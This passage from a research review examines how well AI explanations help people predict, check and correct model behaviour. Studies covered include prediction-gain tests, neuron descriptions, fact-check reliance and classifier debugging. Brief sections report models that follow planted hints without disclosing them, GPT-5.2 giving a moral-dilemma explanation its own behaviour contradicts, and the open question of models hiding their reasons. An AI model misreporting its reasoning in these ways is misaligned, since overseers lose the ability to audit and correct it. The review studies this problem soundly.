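In the final experiment, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions, each participant with hints from one of four training methods. These are the researchers' estimates after adjusting for differences between texts and participants:

| What the training rewarded | Human accuracy | 95% interval |
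|---|---|---|
| Simulated human decisions, learned from people | 63.7% | 60.4–66.8% |
| Simulated decisions, learned from a language model | 55.1% | 50.9–59.2% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 51.0% | 47.5–54.5% |

The fourth method rewarded the model for classifying the text correctly itself, and people given its hints were also more than 8 points behind. Data from real people seems to have mattered. A language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time, so its decisions poorly predicted which hints would help somebody who found the task hard. The language model that chose between hints also preferred those suggesting a human author for over 83% of the AI-written texts. The comparison used a language model's preferences, so it doesn't show that human preferences would have failed in the same way.

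Helping people make better decisions, which Sun calls utility, is a separate aim from plausibility and faithfulness. The reward doesn't depend on whether people like a hint or on what produced a model's answer, and in this task the model didn't have to give an answer. Even if it had given one, the hints could help people without describing its reasoning, as random highlights did in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

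Something similar may have happened here. The model can often identify whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and its wording can suggest the answer without stating it, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "neatly balanced" suggests a machine, and "informal emotive language" suggests a person. Participants may have learned which features distinguish the texts, or they may have just followed the suggestion. The experiment can't show which. It also had no group without hints, so it doesn't show how much the hints improved people's judgement.

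## Studies of people predicting and checking model answers

To find out how much an explanation helps, researchers have to decide what it should help people do, then compare their performance with and without it. A loan officer who reads "The applicant's debts are too high for her income" may get better at predicting which other applications the model will decline, or at judging whether it was right to decline this one. Either improvement can happen without the other, and she may like the explanation without improving at either task.

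### Measuring a gain in prediction

In the usual prediction test, an observer sees an input and the model's answer, then a changed input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The observer does this with the model's explanation and without it. Researchers then calculate:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the loan officer sees one refusal by the debt model and predicts its decisions on 20 altered applications. She gets 14 right without the explanation (70%) and 17 right with it (85%). The gain is 15 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.30, or 50%, because she makes half as many mistakes. If the same explanation came from the postcode model, she might get only 12 right (60%). The gain would then be −10 points and the normalised gain −33%, because the explanation misled her.

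These studies need a condition without explanations, because observers can often predict a model's answer by working out the right answer themselves, especially if the model is usually right.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Some earlier studies asked people to predict the model's answer on the same input that the explanation was about. The explanation can then reveal the answer. LIME's word scores, for instance, usually come with the model's predicted probability, and a written explanation such as "The reviewer admires the film's looks" clearly points to the label "positive". People can therefore score perfectly without learning anything about how the model would treat another review.

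Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped students predict a model's answers. Students first studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second version, students saw an input with the model's answer and predicted what the model would do with an altered copy. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. They also required a prediction for every input, so that a method couldn't look better than it was by explaining only a few cases well.

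The study compared five explanation methods, using over 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates on film reviews and on census records from which a model predicted income. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11 points. A "prototype" method, which points to the most similar example stored in the model, raised their accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. None of the methods clearly helped with film reviews, where the changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points.

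Even the two clear gains need some caution, because they come from 20 overlapping comparisons and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Students also made their second set of predictions after more practice. But the margins of error were around 9 points or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Predicting answers to related questions

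Written explanations often contain a general claim that observers can apply to new questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that the sandwich contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

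To measure this, the researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation. Annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps but had to follow the explanation where it was relevant. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives four of them, its precision is 67%.

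On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. People made the judgements for this dataset. GPT-4 made them for a second dataset, about which of two replies readers preferred, after a check showed that its judgements agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

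When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect badly misleading explanations. But precision doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without them. Some of the 80% precision may come from questions where the model's answer was easy to guess without an explanation.

People also rated how factually correct and logical each explanation was. Among explanations of the same answer or question, these plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this result, because different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38. But that figure covers only the noise in the ratings, and precision is noisy too. If an explanation has six usable questions, changing one answer moves its precision by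 17 points. The study may have missed a weak relation, but it doesn't support using approval as a substitute for testing predictions.

### Larger gains, with models as observers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the questions in each pair described real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. This also reduces a problem with freely written questions, where predicting the model's answer can require knowing beliefs that its explanation doesn't mention. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks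 a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs.

The observers were five language models, not people. On average, they predicted every tested model better with its explanations than without them. Results for some of the 18 models were:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
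|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |

Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer, even if it came from a different model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Normalised gains fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, so by this measure the replacement explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

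The models' own explanations therefore pass Nisbett and Wilson's test of beating an outsider, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues reasonably conclude from this difference that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide, but most of the gain doesn't depend on that knowledge.

The size of the gain also varied by observer, from about 5 points for the two strongest to 11 or 12 for the other three. Without explanations, the observers too often predicted that the answer would change. Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut that to 20%. People might gain more or less than any of these models. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar before-and-after test with both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive,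 though it covers only one domain.

For 6% to 15% of question pairs, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little strong because the observers may have been wrong without them too. But the term clearly fits some examples. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the four men rather than let the car continue towards the four women.

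Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. For every Gemma 3 model, explanations made predictions of its moral choices worse. On income prediction, the misleading cases were more common when a person's education or occupation changed than when their race, sex or age did, so the models seem to have had trouble describing how they used relevant facts.

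Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who knew its most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

### How this fits with hint tests

These results are compatible with those of hint tests, in which models often follow a planted hint without mentioning it, because the two kinds of test vary different things. The altered medical records contain no planted hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. A model's explanations could therefore predict its answers on nine out of ten such records even if they omitted a hint every time one appeared.

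The prediction test also measures partial success, whereas a hint test is pass or fail on a single influence. A normalised gain of 35% on the prediction test still leaves 65% of the observers' errors uncorrected. An explanation can therefore be useful on average but fail badly in the case that matters most to an auditor.

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models learn to resist hints, because fewer answers change. This is a good reason for another test, but it doesn't make the remaining omissions less serious. They acknowledge that an average result can't guarantee safety in the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations that work on ordinary questions would still work if a model had something to gain by hiding its reasons.

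### Predicting activity inside a model

In some studies, observers predict a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). A neuron is a small unit of a network that produces a number, its activation, for each token. GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

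For example, GPT-4 might describe a neuron as responding to words of praise:

| | a | gorgeous | witty | seductive | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Predicted from the description | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.79. The description works well here except for "seductive", which the observer didn't recognise as praise. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 307,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of the others scored much lower.

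Checking a description against a neuron's measured activations is more direct than asking whether the description sounds sensible, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested this effect in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) by artificially raising the activity of internal features and examining the text the model produced. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature often failed to capture its effect. Descriptions based on the words it made more likely did better, and combining both kinds of information worked best overall.

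### Finding mistakes in a solution

Checking an answer is a different task from predicting one, because the checker needs to know whether the reasoning is right, whichever model produced it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of displaying solutions to school maths problems. One was ordinary text. The other three showed the solution as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram of connected steps, and let students move through it with buttons.

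Each of 125 undergraduates used one display to check ten solutions, nine of which contained a mistake. If they called a solution wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
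| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are weak evidence on their own. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. An interactive display might have just made students more suspicious, and one correct solution per student is too few to tell us much about false alarms. The researchers chose this proportion so that they could cover nine types of mistake without tiring the students.

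Identifying the faulty step is better evidence, since a random choice among four to seven steps would be right 14–25% of the time. Participants did better on this measure with each of the three interactive displays than with ordinary text. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not statistically significant. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is probably an error.

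The interactive displays had buttons, a summary of the problem and coloured variables, so it isn't clear which feature helped. Students were most satisfied with the diagram but preferred the interactive text for studying maths, although those who used the interactive text identified slightly fewer faulty steps.

None of this concerns faithfulness, because the solutions didn't record how any model had reached an answer. They came from a dataset in which researchers had deliberately inserted the mistakes.

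### Deciding whether to rely on a fact-check

In many real tasks, people can check an answer against evidence as well as against its explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this with 208 people, who each saw eight claims and a language model's verdict on them. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty.

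One group saw explanations of the verdict. Another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw only the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, and then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. Half the verdicts were wrong.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
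|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People liked having explanations, but explanations made no reliable difference to how often they used right or wrong verdicts. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. But people who had explanations were much less likely to open every document, perhaps because a summary was enough. That saves time if the summary is accurate, but people who skip the documents can't notice what it leaves out.

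Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Self-reported reasons have the limits that Nisbett and Wilson described, but the record of which documents participants opened supports this report. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim.

Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence let people evaluate the verdicts successfully, but their experiment can't establish this because every group had access to the evidence. "Successfully" is also a generous description, since people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The documents may have influenced people even more if the researchers hadn't changed the task. In early trials, people who had to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers asked about the model's verdict instead and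 added a time limit.

### Explanations that change the judge's mind

An explanation can also affect a person's opinion of an answer without giving them new evidence. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 commonsense questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both a correct answer and a wrong one. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for the answer "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and its argument against was that many people share theirs.

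People rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These ratings measure the plausibility of the answer, not of the explanation. The averages were:

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Social questions, wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| General questions, correct | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
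| General questions, wrong | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People who read an argument for a wrong answer rated that answer about half a point higher than people who read no argument, but those who read an argument for a correct answer rated it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain. The lower ratings could also reflect differences between the two groups of raters, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

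The comparison between arguments for and against avoids that problem because the researchers collected both sets of ratings for the new study. Answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for them than with one against them. The same model wrote both kinds of argument, so its ability to argue well for an answer is weak evidence of whether the answer is right or why a model would choose it.

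Arguments for wrong answers also raised language models' ratings, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, which was more than they raised people's. This is a problem for studies that replace human judges with models. Human raters who are supposed to judge an answer independently should do so before reading the model's explanation, because the explanation is usually an argument for the model's own answer.

### When ratings and performance disagree

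Whether people like an explanation is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure, but it has been a poor guide to the other two. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. The ratings didn't appear to indicate which explanations helped students predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a display that combined several methods, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

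Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI system's help. Results from a task in which people predicted the system's decisions also did not carry over to a task in which they made the decisions themselves.

Given the second finding, a prediction test can't establish that an explanation helps people spot a model's mistakes. A loan officer may learn to predict exactly when a model will decline an application and still not know which refusals are mistakes. To choose explanations that help her decide, a bank would have to measure her decisions, including how often she accepts the model's errors.

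## Studies of people correcting models through explanations

A loan officer who learns that a model refuses people because of their postcodes can overrule one refusal, but the model will treat the next applicant the same way unless somebody changes it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* describes the process of changing a model as a loop. People mark what is wrong with an explanation, and the developer uses their marks to change the model. The developer then tests the result and can start again with new explanations.

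The survey covers 15 studies from 2009 to 2021, mostly on text classifiers and all on English text. People gave the feedback in ten of them, and four others simulated it with a program.

### Noticing a false cue

People can correct a model's fault only if someone notices it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would notice a fault in an image classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photos, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

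Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten photos that a classifier had labeled as husky or wolf. The classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after LIME had highlighted the parts of each photo that influenced the label.

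| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 60 extra photos had shown that the classifier used what the highlights pointed to. But almost half of the students had suspected the snow before seeing the highlights, and their training had prepared them for this kind of fault. Being asked the same questions twice may also have made some students think harder, and no group answered twice without highlights for comparison. The students only detected the fault, and nobody went on to correct the classifier.

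### One word through the loop

Ribeiro and colleagues completed the loop with a text classifier that sorted posts from online newsgroups into "atheism" and "Christianity". The posts contain names that appear mostly under one label. One of them is "Keith", which Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, later found among the prominent words for "atheism" in their own classifiers. For such a word, the loop works like this:

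1. The classifier labels a post "atheism", and LIME gives "Keith" a high score.
2. A person marks "Keith" as a word that shouldn't count.
3. The developer deletes "Keith" from the training posts and trains a new classifier.
4. The developer tests the new classifier on texts in which the name doesn't give away the label.

The last step requires texts from another source, because newsgroup posts set aside for testing contain the same names. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two topics. They used these pages to compare the original classifier with one trained on posts from which they had removed many misleading words by hand.

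| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the newsgroup posts would choose the original, which is not much better than guessing on the web pages.

The researchers next asked crowd workers to improve the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post, and marked words to delete. The researchers trained a new classifier from each worker's marks, showed each new classifier to five more people, then repeated the process, producing 250 classifiers in the final round. Average accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers didn't know existed, although each chain of three workers spent less than 11 minutes in total.

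The classifiers also improved more when an algorithm picked posts that covered many different influential words than when it picked posts at random. With the algorithm's choices, people removed 200 words on average. At least half of them agreed on 174 words, but all of them agreed on only 68. The study reports no comparison in which somebody deleted 200 influential words without judging them, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from people's judgement.

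### Changing weights, examples or training

Deleting a word from the training data works with any classifier, but people can also change a simple enough classifier directly. The survey describes a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people without a background in machine learning did this by adjusting a bar chart of word importance. The classifier was Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the evidence together.

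Suppose "Keith" is eight times as common in atheism posts as in Christianity posts, and "atheists" is three times as common. If the two labels are otherwise equally likely, a post with both words has odds of 24 to 1 in favour of "atheism", or a probability of 96%. If someone lowers the bar for "Keith" until the word has no effect, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.

The bars correspond to the classifier's own parameters, so the explanation is faithful and a correction takes effect without retraining. Kulesza and colleagues recommended letting people undo their changes and see the effects as they go. This matters because a change that fixes one answer can spoil others. But a language model has no single parameter for the influence of "Keith", so people can't correct it by adjusting a bar.

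Teso and Kersting (2019) turned corrections into new training examples. As Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe the method, the system picks an unlabelled text, classifies it, explains the result with LIME, and lets the user remove irrelevant words from the explanation. It then generates extra examples from the correction and retrains the classifier. For instance, it might copy an atheism post several times, replacing "Keith" with other words, so that the classifier must use other evidence for the label in the copies. But the original post still links "Keith" to atheism, so the copies may weaken the false cue without removing it.

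Teso and Kersting tested this with simulated users. They used a statistical method to pick 20% of the words as relevant, and a program gave feedback based on that choice. This setup can test whether good corrections improve a classifier, but not whether people would give them. A developer could also use the same marks in a gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues.

Correcting a model's reasoning matters to users even when its answers are right. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* reports that Schramowski and colleagues (2020) found people trusted a model less when explanations showed that its correct predictions relied on the wrong reasons.

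### Switching off internal features

In the FIND study, people corrected parts of the model instead of single answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used small neural networks with 30 internal features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. They showed each feature as a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers said which label, if any, the cloud fitted. If the majority's choice differed from the label the feature supported in the network, the researchers switched the feature off.

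The network calculates its probabilities p as follows:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f contains the features' values, W their weights for each label, and b a constant for each label. Q starts as a grid of ones that multiplies the weights entry by entry. If a feature for names has a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "atheism", it adds 3 to that label's score. Setting the feature's entries in Q to zero removes its contribution. The researchers then retrained the output layer on the original data so that the remaining features could make up for the removed ones.

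They first checked whether people could judge features from word clouds. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that people rated highest made the classifier much worse, while switching off the ten they rated lowest slightly improved it. This is an intervention test of the explanations, and the word clouds did well.

Two of the later experiments produced these averages over three networks:

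| Task | Features switched off | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism or Christianity | 14.3 of 30 | F1 on newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| | | F1 on web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 of 30 | Gender disparity in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| | | Gender disparity in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |

The religion results follow the same pattern as before, with a small loss on familiar posts and a larger gain on the web pages.

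The same procedure failed on abusive language. The original classifiers tended to treat posts about women as abusive, and the crowd workers' feedback increased gender bias. Workers had been instructed not to treat gendered words as evidence of abuse, but many features responded to phrases that combined a gendered word with an insult, and those features stayed on. Such phrases are reasonable evidence of abuse, so the features' word clouds don't look wrong, even though the features may also teach the classifier to associate women with abuse.

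One annotator then switched off every feature whose prominent phrases included gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. That reduced bias on three of the four measures but lowered F1 by 4% and 1% on the two test sets.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

Names and snow are easy to recognise as false cues once somebody points them out. The survey cites a criticism that many experiments in this field are too easy, because a developer could remove punctuation and names automatically, without human feedback. It also reports that explanations have helped people notice faulty models in some studies, but that this is harder when the fault isn't obvious.

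People's habits make subtle faults harder to find. One study in the survey found that people focus their feedback on the few features that differ most from what they expect, and ignore the rest. They may therefore not mark a false cue that resembles good evidence. Another study found that some users didn't understand how the absence of a word could make a classifier more certain, and a highlight can't show them a missing word.

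People can still catch some less obvious cues. In classifiers trained on clothing reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found a feature that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared when a parent was pleased with a purchase. The researchers switched off this feature and several others based on crowd workers' votes. Accuracy improved on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products, but less clearly than on the religion web pages, partly because most of the features were already sound.

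None of these studies directly compares people who know what the false cue is with people who don't. An experiment could make this comparison by planting a cue in some models but not others and telling only half the participants what it is. If participants also "found" the cue in models without it, their success with the other models would be weaker evidence that they can detect it.

### Editing a chain of thought

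People can correct a language model's written reasoning directly. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called HIPPO that displays DeepSeek R1's chain of thought as a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate parts of the tree. HIPPO also pauses to request information from users when the reasoning contains an assumption about them, such as their holiday budget. It then puts the edited text back into the prompt, and the model writes a new answer.

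Editing a chain of thought changes the text that conditions one answer but not the model's parameters. If a loan officer deletes "This postcode has a high default rate" from a chain of thought, the same model handles the next application. Even for the current application, the model may still use the postcode without mentioning it, because the postcode is still on the form.

Sixteen people tried HIPPO and a plain-text version in which they could also edit the reasoning. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Their average ratings, out of seven, included:

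| | Plain text | HIPPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Were aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Felt confident about their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Were satisfied with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

The participants answered nine such questions, so the result for confidence could easily be due to chance. The ratings for control are more convincing, but they measure how much control people felt they had. Pang and colleagues didn't systematically analyse how edits changed the answers, and they acknowledge that a chain of thought may not represent the model's actual reasoning.

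In one case, a participant added that the friend tended to "gaslight", and the new answer included advice about that. The addition clearly affected the answer, but it was new information about the friend, so the participant could presumably have had the same effect by putting it in the question. HIPPO also highlights connections between the answer and parts of the reasoning. Another language model chooses these connections by comparing meanings, so a highlight doesn't show that that part of the reasoning influenced the answer.

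A stricter test would delete one step, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and generate several answers with and without the step. Lanham and colleagues' truncation results suggest that the effect would depend on the task.

### Editing rules that become the model

Editing an explanation has a more lasting effect if the edited version can be converted back into a model. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, did this with small neural networks that predicted income, house prices and heart disease from a few facts about each case. Their system, CoExplain, displays a network as a decision tree, lets people edit the tree, and builds a new network from the result.

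Take the rule "if the living area is at least 2,000 square feet and the building grade is at least 8, the price is high". One pair of artificial neurons represents whether the first condition is true or false, and another pair does the same for the second. If p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false, the next layer combines them:

p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 only if both conditions are true. If several rules lead to the same answer, the last layer adds up their results and caps the total at 1. CoExplain replaces the true-or-false tests with smooth curves so it can train the network further. It can then suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of the rules, and the user chooses which suggestions to accept.

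The researchers arranged for people and the model to start with different knowledge. They split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the model on one, and gave participants guideline rules taken from the other. Forty-three people then used one of three versions:

| | Read-only rules | Editable rules | Editable rules with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
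| Predicted the model's answers: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the model's answers: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the model's answers: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like that behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

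People who edited the rules predicted the model's answers better, but they were partly predicting the results of rules they had just written. Editing moved the models towards the guidelines but made them less accurate on the kind of data they had learned from. The accuracy gain on the guideline data varied so much between tasks that the overall difference between the three versions was not statistically significant. A bank that adopted its loan officers' rules would benefit only if those rules suited its future applicants better than the old model did.

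The displayed trees gave the same answers as the networks in about 97% of cases. Matching answers alone wouldn't show that a tree describes how its network works. A better reason to believe it does, at least before further training, is that the network starts as a translation of the user's rules. Large language models don't start this way, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their method extends directly to language reasoning.

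### Corrections to something the model did not use

Most of these methods depend on the explanation accurately showing what the model relies on. Suppose an explanation highlights "Keith", but the classifier relies on "Schneider", another name common in the atheism posts. If a user marks "Keith" and the developer deletes it from the training data, the new classifier makes the same mistakes as the old one, but the user may believe the problem is solved.

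Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried word clouds with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, but got less promising results than with their main networks. They suggest that the word clouds may not have accurately shown what the features did. If so, people were judging the features on misleading information.

How people feel about the process won't show this. The survey describes one study in which giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system whether or not the system improved, and another in which the chance to give feedback restored some of the trust people had lost because of poor explanations.

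Accuracy on texts without the false cue is better evidence. A developer could make "Keith" equally common under both labels in a set of test posts, then compare classifiers trained with and without the correction. With invented figures, the possible outcomes look like this:

| | Ordinary test posts | Posts where "Keith" is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 92% | 65% |
| After it, if the classifier had relied on "Keith" | 88% | 80% |
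| After it, if the classifier had relied on something else | 92% | 65% |

Before anyone corrects the classifier, the developer can also test the highlight by replacing "Keith" with another name in individual posts.

Both checks require someone to know which cue to test. Texts from a different source, like the religion web pages, can also expose false cues that nobody has identified. But these texts differ from the training posts in many ways, so a better score on them shows that the classifier has improved but not which correction was responsible.
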